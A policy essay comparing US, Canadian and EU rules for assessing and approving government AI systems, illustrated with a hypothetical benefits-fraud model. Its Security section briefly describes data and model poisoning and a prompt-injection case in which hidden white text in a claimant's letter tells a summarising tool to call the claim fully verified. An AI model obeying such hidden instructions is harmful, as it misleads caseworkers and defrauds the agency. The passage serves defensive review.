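A team can lower its score without lying. The benefits agency could defend calling a six-week loss of income a "moderate" economic impact, because the claimant eventually gets the money back, or a "high" one, because some claimants will lose their homes before then. A manager with a deadline will probably find the argument for "moderate" more persuasive.

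Publication is one check, since a claimant's lawyer can read the answers and the reasons. Peer review is a stronger check. Reviewers using the Government of Canada's draft checklist, *Complete the review checklist*, assess whether the answers are accurate, whether the documents support them, and whether any discrepancies point to a different impact level. But the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* confirms that only projects in Levels II, III and IV must have peer review, and the department chooses its own reviewer.

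A project that wrongly scores itself into Level I also avoids review by the expert most likely to notice the mistake. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage the Employment Insurance workload lists a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. These scores put the system in Level I under the rules of the time, so it needed no peer review or notice. The scores may be right, but the directive didn't require anyone outside the project to check them. Having experts review a random sample of Level I assessments would be an inexpensive way to find out how often such scores are wrong.

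The American design has the same weakness in another form, because the independent reviewer enters only after an agency has labelled a use high-impact.

### When nobody knows the answer

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. An earlier version of its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had the same instruction.

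This is cautious for the mitigation questions, because a team that doesn't know whether its system keeps an audit trail gets no credit for one. It has the opposite effect on the risk questions. A team that hasn't found out whether its algorithm will be hard to interpret or explain must answer as if it will be easy, which lowers its score.

When a score is near the threshold between two levels, this can decide the level. Suppose answering "Yes" to that question adds three points, as in the example in the code notes. A project that would score 88 if the team knew its algorithm was hard to explain would score 85 if the team didn't know whether it was. Rounded to whole percentages, these scores are 52% (Level III) and 50% (Level II).

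A practical argument for the instruction is that teams know very little at the start of the design phase. If they had to assume the worst every time they were unsure, many projects would start near Level IV and teams would soon stop taking the first score seriously. That argument is much weaker for the second assessment, just before live use, because not knowing by then whether an algorithm is explainable is itself a risk. When unsure, departments could choose the lowest option in the first assessment and the highest in the second.

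The 2025 questionnaire lets departments answer "Unsure" when asked whether the training data represents the people served and whether it contains biases, and "Unknown" when asked what proportion of clients the system will affect. They must explain why they don't know. Readers of the published result can then at least tell a team that checked for bias and found none from one that didn't check.

### What a score of 56% measures

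The percentage is a sum of weighted answers. It does not measure the probability of harm or the share of claimants who will suffer it, and there is no reason to think that a system at 60% is twice as dangerous as one at 30%.

Adding up the answers also lets low scores in some areas hide a severe problem in another. The data area is worth more points than the impact area. A project with the maximum score for both impact and decision, and zero for everything else, would have 60 points, or 36%, and land in Level II. No real project would have those exact answers, but a system could have the effects the directive describes for Level IV, which are very high, irreversible and perpetual, and still score well below the 76% needed for that level. A rule placing any system with an irreversible, very high impact in at least Level III would fix this without changing the weights.

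The boundaries between levels are also inexact. The guidance gives the bands in whole percentages, with no rule for scores that fall between them. Raw scores of 43, 85, 86, 127 and 128 do, so their level depends on how the tool rounds. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) describes repeated revisions to the criteria, the requirements and the scoring algorithm. An unchanged system could therefore move to another level because the government has published a new version of the tool.

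Still, a rough number is easier to challenge than a finding under the American test. Someone who thinks 56% is too low can find the answer they disagree with and calculate how much it changes the score. Under the American test, someone who disputes a finding that an output is not "a principal basis" for a decision has only a short published justification to examine.

### The cost for modest systems

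Canada's directive covers many more kinds of system than M-25-21 does at its high-impact level. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers tools that summarise a client's information for an officer or combine records from several sources, even if the officer makes the final decision. Unlike M-25-21, the directive also covers software that only follows rules written by people, if those rules replace or assist someone's judgement. It excludes simple calculations and clear legal criteria, such as a minimum age.

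Every system in scope therefore requires some paperwork. The earlier version of the tool had around 80 questions and took at least 35 minutes to complete, and the current version has 106. Answering them is probably the smallest part of the work, since the team must first gather documents and consult its lawyers and privacy staff. Departments must also test and monitor every system, even at Level I, and tell people how to challenge its decisions. Routine maintenance and security patches don't trigger a new assessment.

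The seven American practices add no work for most systems, which fall outside the high-impact category, and a lot of work for the few inside it. Even a modest tool that falls just inside the category needs all seven, including an independent review and a signed risk acceptance. The personnel agency's complaint that the label discourages useful projects is most convincing for tools like these. If there were a middle level, an agency could give these tools a short assessment and one outside reader, and would have less reason to argue that they don't belong in the high-impact category.

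Even with more levels, an agency would not know how well a system must perform. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the Canadian directive, said in parliamentary testimony published by openparliament.ca that people who had to apply the directive wanted to know "the bar that they'd need to meet", and that nobody had developed one. Under Appendix C, the benefits agency would know how many experts to consult about its model, but not whether those experts should accept 3,500 wrongly flagged claims.

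## What reviewers examine: purpose, data, fairness, security, privacy and human oversight

M-25-21 asks the independent reviewer only to identify "any potential concerns or gaps" in the impact assessment, so the reviewer must decide what counts as a gap. A light review may be enough for a tool that sorts office mail, but the benefits model needs a thorough one because it can interrupt people's income.

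| Subject | Question | Light review | Deep review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What is the system for, and is it better than the current process? | Read a short statement of the use and its legal basis | Check a trial against staff working without the system |
| Data | Do the data suit this use? | Read a summary of sources and known gaps | Trace sample records to their origin and test the system on local cases |
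| Fairness | Which groups suffer most of the errors? | Compare results for groups the agency already records | Measure error rates by group, with enough cases from the smallest groups |
| Security | Can somebody manipulate the system or steal data through it? | Confirm that the security authorisation covers the AI | Have testers attack the system |
| Privacy | Does the system need this personal data, and who will see it? | Confirm that an existing privacy assessment covers the new use | Examine every data field, retention period and disclosure |
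| Human oversight | Will staff catch the system's mistakes? | Read the procedure and the staffing plan | Plant known mistakes and count how many staff catch |

Under M-25-21, the reviewer has no veto and can only give the accepting official a written reason for refusal. The EU's AI Act divides the same subjects between two organisations. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke published in July 2026, the provider is responsible for the data (Article 10), for a design that people can oversee (Article 14), and for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must in many cases assess the effects on fundamental rights (Article 27).

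### Purpose

The agency could describe the purpose of the benefits model as ranking new claims so that investigators can check the top 5,000, with no payment stopped until a caseworker has read the file. A reviewer can test whether the system does this, and can tell later if the agency has started using it for something else. "Supporting fraud prevention" would be a less useful description because almost any result would satisfy it.

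M-25-21 requires agencies to compare the expected benefit with their existing process. The model finds about 1,400 more frauds than random checks would, but investigators don't pick claims at random. If they already find 900 frauds in 5,000 checks by following tips, the model adds only 600.

A trial in Colorado shows how much the choice of comparison matters. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) worked with the US Department of Labor and Colorado's unemployment insurance agency. They built a tool that reads a claim, suggests what to follow up, and drafts questions for the claimant and the former employer. They then compared questions written for real past cases by the AI alone, by staff using the AI, and by staff working unaided. The state's quality assurance team graded the results.

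The AI did much better than the agency's historical record, and the staff who used it rated it highly. But in the trial, it improved neither quality nor speed compared with unaided staff. The unaided staff may have done better than the historical record because they had no backlog or knew somebody would grade their work. An agency that looked only at past performance and user satisfaction would have credited the AI with an improvement that staff also achieved without it.

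The trial did find that the tool may have reduced differences between staff members, which would be a benefit if a claimant's result depends on who opens the file. In a separate evaluation of a chatbot that helps caseworkers find benefits for their clients, Chen, Esposito and colleagues reported that such tools can improve accuracy, particularly for newer staff. A deep review would therefore look at new and experienced staff separately.

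A fair comparison can also favour the AI, because existing processes are often poor. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44% of food stamp denials are incorrect. M-25-21 requires the assessment to cover the effects of both using and not using AI, so a reviewer should object if the agency lists only the AI's mistakes.

The agency also needs legal authority for the use. A law that allows it to verify claimants' incomes may not allow it to score their behaviour. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has departments state whether a project needs new legal authority, and advises them to involve lawyers at the concept stage, before they develop or buy anything.

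Even a lawful and useful system can cause harm if another office uses it for a different purpose. Suppose the city's housing office asks for the list of flagged claimants and starts turning them away. Seventy per cent of the people on the list are honest, and the caseworker who was supposed to read each file plays no part in the housing decision. Under M-25-21, a significant change of purpose counts as a significant modification, so the agency has to reassess the system. The EU's AI Act goes further when a deployer makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose, because the deployer then takes on the provider's duties.

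The reviewer should advise refusal if the agency has no legal authority for the use or can't say what the system is supposed to improve. If the assessment doesn't compare the system with the current process, that is easier to fix and usually justifies sending the assessment back.

### Data

Accurate records can still be unsuitable for a particular use. The benefits model learns from past investigations, and the agency knows a claim was fraudulent only if somebody investigated it. If investigators concentrated on one district for years, most of the recorded fraud will be there. The model will then direct investigators back to that district, and their findings will seem to confirm the model's predictions.

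Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to examine their data for biases that could harm people, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning after launch to eliminate or reduce the risk of such loops as far as possible.

The best evidence would come from investigating a random sample of the claims the model did not flag. Only 500 of the 95,000 unflagged claims are fraudulent, so a sample of 1,900 would turn up about ten frauds and take more than 300 hours at ten minutes a claim. The head of a fraud unit with targets to meet won't like spending that time, but without such a sample the agency doesn't know what the model misses or whether the missed frauds have something in common.

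Reviewers should also ask what period the data cover. Magesh and colleagues used only claims filed from January 2022 onwards, because claims from the height of the pandemic were unusual. That is sensible for a tool meant for ordinary years, but it left the worst of the pandemic out of the training data. The national share of unemployment payments made on time fell from 90% to 52% during that period, and an agency would most want help in another such crisis.

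M-25-21 requires a summary of the data used to design, train, test and operate the AI, including how the agency or vendor collected and prepared them and why they suit the purpose. Article 10 of the AI Act requires the data themselves to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also reflect the place and setting where the system will operate. Providers must identify gaps that prevent compliance and explain how to deal with them. A good summary from an American agency could still describe unsuitable data, and the reviewer would then have to raise that as a concern.

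#### When the supplier withholds the model

Agencies often buy systems without getting access to the code, the training data or the model. As an alternative to querying the system themselves, M-25-21 lets them give the vendor evaluation data and collect the results. For the benefits model, a careful test might go like this:

1. Collect recent claims whose outcomes the agency has settled, from the offices that will use the system.
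2. Send the claims to the vendor's system without the outcomes, so that the vendor can't adjust the model to fit them.
3. Compare the ranking with the outcomes, both overall and for different groups of claimants.
4. Send pairs of claims that differ in only one field, such as the postcode, and see whether the ranking changes.

The fourth step can show that a postcode moves a claim up the list, but not why. The test also can't rule out that the vendor trained the model on some of the claims used in the test, which would make the results look better than they should. M-25-21 encourages agencies to guard against this overlap.

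Reviewers may be able to make these checks only if the contract allows it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat advises departments to have their lawyers look for licence terms and trade secrets that could limit a department's ability to access and test a system. The AI Act requires providers to state the system's tested accuracy in its instructions for use, and its performance for particular groups "when appropriate". These figures help, but they may come from tests on claimants in another country. If the contract prevents the agency from testing the model on its own claims, the reviewer has good reason to recommend refusing approval.

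### Fairness

The benefits model wrongly flags 3,500 honest claimants. Suppose one group, perhaps people born abroad, makes up 20% of honest claimants but receives 1,400 of those false flags.

| | The group | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants | 19,600 | 78,400 | 98,000 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 1,400 | 2,100 | 3,500 |
| False-flag rate | 7.1% | 2.7% | 3.6% |

An honest member of the group has about a one in 14 chance of a false flag, compared with one in 37 for everyone else. If both had the same rate, the group would receive 700 false flags instead of 1,400. The overall rate of 3.6% doesn't show this difference, so a reviewer can't assess fairness from overall accuracy alone.

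M-25-21 doesn't expressly require error rates by group. Langevin (2026) argues in *Who Governs Government AI?* that US policy has moved from preventing discrimination to offering remedies afterwards. The 2024 memorandum required agencies to identify and mitigate effects on equity and fairness and to monitor for discrimination, while M-25-21, which replaced it, relies on documentation and appeals. Langevin is broadly right, although agencies must still describe how they plan to reduce unlawful discrimination and must monitor for breaches of civil rights law. Appeals are a weak remedy for discrimination because a claimant can show that one flag was wrong but can't see that their group's error rate is more than twice everyone else's.

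#### Small groups

Error rates for small groups are hard to measure because a random test sample contains few of their members. In a sample of 2,000 honest claims, about 400 would come from the group in the table. If their true false-flag rate is 7.1%, the measured rate will usually fall between 4.6% and 9.7%, which is precise enough to notice a problem.

A group that makes up 1% of honest claimants would contribute only about 20 claims to the same sample. Even if the group's true false-flag rate were also 7.1%, there would be a 23% chance of finding no false flags among those claims, and assessors might then report that the model never wrongly flags the group's members.

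To measure a rate of about 7% to within two percentage points, the agency needs roughly 640 honest claims from each group. A random sample of 3,200 honest claims would include that many from the larger group, but the smaller group would require a sample of 64,000. Sampling the smaller group separately, or combining several years of claims, is much cheaper. If neither is possible, the assessment should give the range within which the rate probably lies instead of a single reassuring figure.

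#### Why fairness measures conflict

The vendor might dispute that the gap between 7.1% and 2.7% shows unfairness, even though it looks like clear evidence. Suppose that 800 of the 2,000 fraudulent claims come from the group and the model performs as follows.

| | The group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 800 | 1,200 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 600 | 900 |
| Share of fraud caught | 75% | 75% |
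| All flags | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 30% | 30% |
| False-flag rate | 7.1% | 2.7% |

The vendor can truthfully say that the model catches the same share of fraud in both populations and that a flag is equally reliable in both. Yet an honest member of the group is still more than twice as likely to receive a false flag. The reason is arithmetic:

*false-flag rate = (fraudulent claims ÷ honest claims) × share of fraud caught × (wrong flags ÷ correct flags)*

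The last two terms are the same for both populations, so the false-flag rate has to be higher where fraud is more common. If the agency equalised the false-flag rates and still caught the same frauds, the group would have 700 false flags and everyone else 2,800. A flag would be correct 46% of the time for the group and 24% of the time for everyone else, so the agency would be checking everyone else on weaker evidence. A model can't satisfy all three measures at once unless it makes no mistakes or fraud is equally common in both populations.

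Neither M-25-21 nor the AI Act specifies which measure should take priority, so it makes sense to choose according to the harm a flag can cause. If a flag stops a payment, the false-flag rate matters most, because it measures the chance that an honest person loses income. If a flag only leads to a ten-minute check, there is a stronger case for prioritizing the reliability of the flags. The agency should choose before it sees the results, since afterwards it can nearly always find a measure that the model passes. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds they have defined in advance.

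The vendor's reply also depends on the figure of 800 fraudulent claims. If investigators have always checked the group more often, they will have found more of its fraud, and the true difference may be much smaller. A reviewer should ask whether the figure came from random checks.

#### Getting the data to measure it

An agency can't compare groups unless it knows who belongs to them. European law restricts the use of especially sensitive data, such as ethnicity and health data, but the amended AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that the amendment extended this exception from high-risk systems to all AI systems and models, but that lawmakers rejected a proposal to relax the requirement that the processing be "strictly necessary".

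To meet the conditions, the organisation must show that it couldn't correct the bias using other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must control and document access to the data, prevent other parties from accessing them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

Removing the sensitive fields from the model is a common alternative, but other fields can stand in for them. A postcode may reveal much about ethnicity, for example. Removal can also reduce accuracy. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) built hiring and lending models for an experiment. They first tried bias-reduction software, but struggled to get satisfactory fairness results for gender and nationality at the same time. They then removed both fields,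 and the lending model's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 84.5%.

A gap between groups doesn't automatically justify refusal, but a reviewer should advise refusal if the agency could have measured the gap and didn't, or if the gap comes from a field with no real connection to fraud and the agency insists on keeping that field.

### Security

US agencies first assign the system a security category. Under FIPS 199, a 2004 NIST standard, they rate the harm that would follow if someone disclosed the system's information, altered it or made it unavailable. Each rating is low, moderate or high, and the highest determines the basic set of security controls. For the benefits model, disclosure might rate as moderate because the files contain incomes and addresses.

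The security category covers only the harm from a security failure, so reviewers can't use a "moderate" rating as the impact level of the AI use. A reviewer should check that the people who granted the security authorisation knew the system contained AI, because AI can fail in ways that an ordinary database doesn't.

Article 15 of the AI Act lists several kinds of attack on AI systems. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data from which a model learns. A fraud ring might file hundreds of small, honest claims that share some feature, wait for the model to learn that the feature is safe, and then file fraudulent claims with the same feature. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with a ready-made component that the developer uses. Attackers can also extract confidential information from a model or craft inputs that cause it to make mistakes. Fraudsters can manipulate inputs without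 breaking into anything, for example by filing in the morning if they discover that the model tends to flag claims filed at night.

Systems that read documents with a language model can also be manipulated by instructions hidden in those documents, because the model can't reliably distinguish text it should process from instructions it should follow. Suppose the agency adds a tool that summarises the letters claimants upload. A claimant could add a sentence in white text on a white background, telling the tool to describe the claim as fully verified. The caseworker wouldn't see the sentence, but the model would process it and might follow it.

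Filters can catch some of these attacks, but it is safer to limit what a successful attack can do. A tool that can approve payments or search other claimants' files could do far more damage than one that can only write a summary, which might mislead a caseworker about one claim. In a deep review, testers should check the tool's permissions and try hiding instructions in the kinds of document that claimants actually send, including scans and photographs.

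NIST has been adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. In August 2025 it proposed a series of "control overlays", which select and adjust controls for particular kinds of system, including generative AI, predictive models and AI agents. Reviewers can use such overlays as checklists, but an agency still has to test its own configuration. Reviewers have the clearest reason to refuse a system if it reads documents from strangers, can take serious actions by itself, and has nothing to stop a document from triggering those actions.

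### Privacy and the European rights assessment

Security and privacy reviewers both ask whether outsiders can access the data, but privacy reviewers also ask whether the agency should have it at all.

In the United States, a privacy impact assessment explains what personal information a system collects, why the agency needs it, how the agency will use and protect it, and who else will receive it. The EU's data protection impact assessment also considers whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. An organisation there that can't reduce a high risk must consult the privacy regulator. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat expects departments to show that the personal information they collect is "demonstrably necessary" for the programme.

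Necessity matters because more data will often make a model slightly better. Suppose adding claimants' bank transactions would raise the number of frauds caught from 1,500 to 1,550. A reviewer looking only at performance would welcome the change, but a privacy reviewer would point out that the agency would be examining the spending of 100,000 people, 98% of them honest, to catch 50 more frauds.

The AI also creates new personal data, such as a claimant's fraud score. The assessment should specify who can see the score, how long the agency keeps it, and whether it is deleted when an investigator clears the claim. M-25-21 warns that models may reveal sensitive details of the data used to develop them. It also recommends contract terms that stop vendors from using agency data to improve their commercial products without express permission.

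Protecting privacy can limit the choice of AI models. Magesh and colleagues kept all claimants' records inside the Colorado agency's secure computing environment, so they needed models that could run there. This ruled out the leading models that companies offer only through their own servers. They accepted the restriction because a real agency would face it too, and testing a system that no agency could lawfully use wouldn't have been much help.

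A reviewer should advise against approving the system when the agency can't explain why it needs an important category of data, or when a vendor insists on keeping claimants' records for its own purposes.

#### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Privacy is only one of the rights that a system can affect, and Article 27 of the AI Act requires a broader assessment before first use. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Critical infrastructure is exempt. The deployer must describe:

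- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use the system
- the people and groups that the system is likely to affect
- the specific harms they might suffer
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what it will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints

For the benefits model, the fourth item should state that honest claimants may miss their rent after a payment stops, because "possible impact on social rights" would be too vague to be useful to an official.

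The American and European assessments each require something the other doesn't. M-25-21 requires an agency to show a benefit, find an independent reviewer and have someone sign to accept the risk, none of which Article 27 requires of a deployer. But an American agency can keep its assessment on file until OMB asks about it, while a European deployer normally has to send its results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products. The deployer doesn't have to wait for the authority's approval.

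Before the 2026 amendment, the European Commission's *Article 27* said only that the rights assessment should "complement" the data protection assessment. The amendment was meant to reduce duplication, and deployers may now refer to parts of the data protection assessment or copy them into the rights assessment. This saves work if the data protection assessment is good, but any vague account of the risks will be repeated in the rights assessment.

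*Assessing high-risk AI* (2025), a report from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), found that many developers, sellers and users of AI in high-risk areas don't know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically. In its press release, FRA calls for clear and consistent guidance. The amended Act assigns the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees AI, to write a template for these assessments. Meanwhile, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights have written a five-phase guide, *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, aimed mainly at public authorities.

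### Human oversight

Agencies often respond to concerns about purpose, data, fairness, security and privacy by promising that a person will check the system's output. That check is useful only if the person has enough time, the right information and the power to overrule the system.

Reviewers can most easily check whether caseworkers have enough time. At ten minutes each, the 5,000 flagged claims need about 830 hours. If the staffing plan provides only 170, caseworkers will have about two minutes per claim, even if the procedure requires more.

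The caseworker also needs information that doesn't come from the model, such as the underlying documents and the fact that 70% of flags are wrong. If the screen shows only a high score and the word "suspicious", the caseworker has no basis for disagreeing with the flag.

A caseworker's power to overrule an AI system depends partly on formal authority and partly on what happens to caseworkers who use that power. If they can confirm the system's flag on a claim with one click but must write a page to clear it, most will confirm more flags than they should. A manager who questions every cleared claim has the same effect.

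The AI Act covers human oversight in more detail than M-25-21. Article 14 requires providers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Under Article 26, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither document requires an agency to measure how many mistakes its overseers catch.

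#### Experiments on deference

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

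If caseworkers cleared false flags as often as the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions, they would clear about 1,600 of the 3,500 and stop payments to about 1,900 honest claimants. If they did only as well as the least experienced radiologists, about 2,800 honest claimants would lose their payments. Much can therefore depend on human review, a safeguard that many assessments describe in one sentence. These figures aren't a forecast, because the radiologists saw wrong suggestions 30% of the time, while 70% of the benefits model's flags are wrong. Caseworkers who notice this may start to clear nearly everything, including the frauds.

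People sometimes depart from an AI's advice, and how they do so can cause new problems. Gaudeul and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Each professional saw 12 pairs and was paid according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed in an earlier task. A third had no AI, a third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

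The warning made little difference, and participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. They favoured women over men without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair AI, and discriminated against women with the generic AI. The fair AI didn't remove nationality bias, partly because participants overrode it in favour of the applicants they preferred.

Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. The researchers describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow automated advice, rather than automation bias. For an approval gate, that label matters less than the fact that the human check didn't prevent discrimination by the generic AI and reintroduced some when the AI was fair.

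The task was artificial and the payments were only a few euros, so real hiring could involve more or less discrimination. Follow-up interviews with 13 participants help explain what might happen at work. Participants saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. An agency that lets caseworkers overrule a model should therefore tell them when it expects them to do so.

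#### Can training or better screens help?

Training alone may not be enough to protect people from flawed AI advice. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, whose advice was sound for one group and contained deliberate errors for the other. About 70% consulted it, and those exposed to the flawed advice did significantly worse. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it didn't fully protect the physicians.

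Showing people how far to trust AI advice looks more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The advice on three of the cases contained serious deliberate errors. Only the treatment group saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, along with a traffic light showing how far to trust its advice on each case. The traffic light was based on ratings from three other language models. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The benefit could therefore be small, and the traffic light could also be wrong, since it relies on AI ratings.

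Studies of real offices also suggest that a reviewer can't tell from the procedure alone how staff will use a score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found from transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. The benefits model shows caseworkers only the most suspicious 5% of claims, where a score might influence them most. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, found that predictions of how long people would stay unemployed changed the behaviour of caseworkers in public employment agencies, but not in the way the agencies intended.

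The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how people are held accountable. An agency therefore has to test its own staff, because a figure from radiologists or recruiters may not apply to benefits caseworkers.

#### Testing the human check

The benefits agency could take 200 flagged claims with known outcomes, half honest and half fraudulent, and mix them into caseworkers' normal work, with no real payments depending on the results. Some caseworkers would see the model's ranking and others only the files. Comparing the two groups' decisions would show how much the ranking sways caseworkers. The same comparison is needed to test Kupor's condition that officials would reach the same result without the AI.

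Suppose caseworkers who see the ranking clear 70 of the 100 honest claims. The agency could then estimate that the human check protects about 2,450 of the 3,500 honest claimants and leaves about 1,050 exposed. It would also need to count how many of the 100 frauds the caseworkers cleared by mistake, since they could protect every honest claimant by clearing every claim. The official deciding whether to accept the remaining risk needs the 1,050 figure, because a statement that a human reviews every decision doesn't show how many honest claimants are still exposed.

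Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the proposed AI Act, argued that organisations shouldn't rely on human oversight if tests find that it fails to prevent harm or increases it. If caseworkers clear very few of the honest claims that the benefits model flags, the reviewer should advise against stopping a payment on the basis of a flag and a caseworker's quick look. The agency could still use the model's ranking but keep paying until an investigator has finished the case.

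## When residual risk is acceptable

The EU's AI Act requires the risk that remains in a high-risk system to be acceptable, but sets no numerical limit. The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, applies this requirement to the residual risk from each hazard and to the system's overall residual risk. The overall judgement matters because small risks add up. If five unrelated faults each gave an honest claimant a 1% chance of losing a payment, an official might accept each one, but the claimant's overall chance of losing the payment would be nearly 5%.

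The provider must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and can't rely on a warning in the manual instead. It must then control the risks that design can't remove, where appropriate, and give users information and any training they need.

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Read literally, it excludes some risks that matter a great deal to claimants. For example, if an agency gives its caseworkers two minutes per file, the provider can do little except warn against this in the instructions.

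### Reading reasonableness into Article 9

The Commission's 2021 proposal was stricter and required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, called this unworkable, partly because a provider can always add one more safeguard. The European Parliament wanted the Act to include the phrase "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and wanted providers to weigh safeguards against the system's benefits. The final text adopted neither version.

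*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) argues that the Act's final text still implies a standard of reasonableness. On this reading, providers must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle from safety engineering that requires adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the reduction in risk is worth. Providers should also be able to explain why the remaining risks are minor, or why safeguards and benefits outweigh them.

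Teichmann also concludes that the amount of acceptable risk shrinks as technology improves, so bias that nobody can remove today may become unacceptable once somebody finds a way. Teichmann adds that remaining bias is probably unacceptable if it produces systematic discrimination, because it then conflicts with the right not to suffer discrimination.

Article 9 partly supports Teichmann's reading, since it refers to risks that providers can "reasonably" mitigate and to an "appropriate balance" in applying safeguards. But its standard for design is "as far as technically feasible", and a feasible design change can still be very expensive. The reading is weakest on benefits, which Article 9 never mentions. Ebers (2024) criticises the Act for lacking a risk-benefit analysis, and the failure of Parliament's amendment suggests Ebers has the better reading on this point.

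### The draft standard

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft harmonised standard for Article 9, could have supplied the missing figure but leaves it to providers. It requires them to set objective criteria for acceptability and "does not specify acceptable risk levels". European standards bodies write harmonised technical standards at the Commission's request, and authorities presume that a provider who follows one meets the matching requirements of the Act.

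The draft broadens the definition of harm to include interference with fundamental rights, even if the person loses nothing and never finds out. A model that flags an honest claimant because of their birthplace might therefore harm them, even if a caseworker clears the flag and the money arrives on time.

The standard isn't finished. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the drafters completed their text in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before public consultation. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German consultation ran until 11 November 2026. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date.

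The last steps could go quickly. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure for AI standards that skips the final vote if the consultation goes well. The drafters would then deal with any comments in the next version. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission must also review the standard and cite it in the EU's Official Journal before the presumption applies.

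A related standard on quality management took legal effect in October 2026, about three months after its adoption, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. If the risk management standard took as long, many providers would have about five months to use it before their duties begin in December 2027.

The process has also drawn criticism for its secrecy. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the standards bodies' work more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Their work influences which harms providers count and whom they consult, even without setting a number.

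### Four tests of acceptability

An organisation that has to set its own criteria can choose among several tests.

| Test | The remaining risk is acceptable if | What the organisation must know |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | It is below a number chosen in advance | The size of the remaining risk |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Any further safeguard would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents is worth | The cost and effect of each further safeguard |
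| Benefit against risk | The system's benefits outweigh it | The benefits and the risk, in comparable terms |
| No worse than before | It is no greater than the risk from the process being replaced | How much harm the existing process does |

Suppose the benefits agency gives its caseworkers more time, and in a new test they clear 80% of the honest claims that the model flags. The number of honest claimants who lose their payments falls from 3,500 to 700. Of those 700, 280 were born abroad. People born abroad make up a fifth of honest claimants but received 1,400 of the false flags.

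| | The group | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants | 19,600 | 78,400 | 98,000 |
| Payments wrongly stopped | 280 | 420 | 700 |
| Share of honest claimants affected | 1.4% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Roughly one in | 70 | 187 | 140 |

The check cuts the total by four fifths, but an honest member of the group is still about 2.7 times as likely as anyone else to lose a payment, because caseworkers clear the same share of false flags inside and outside the group.

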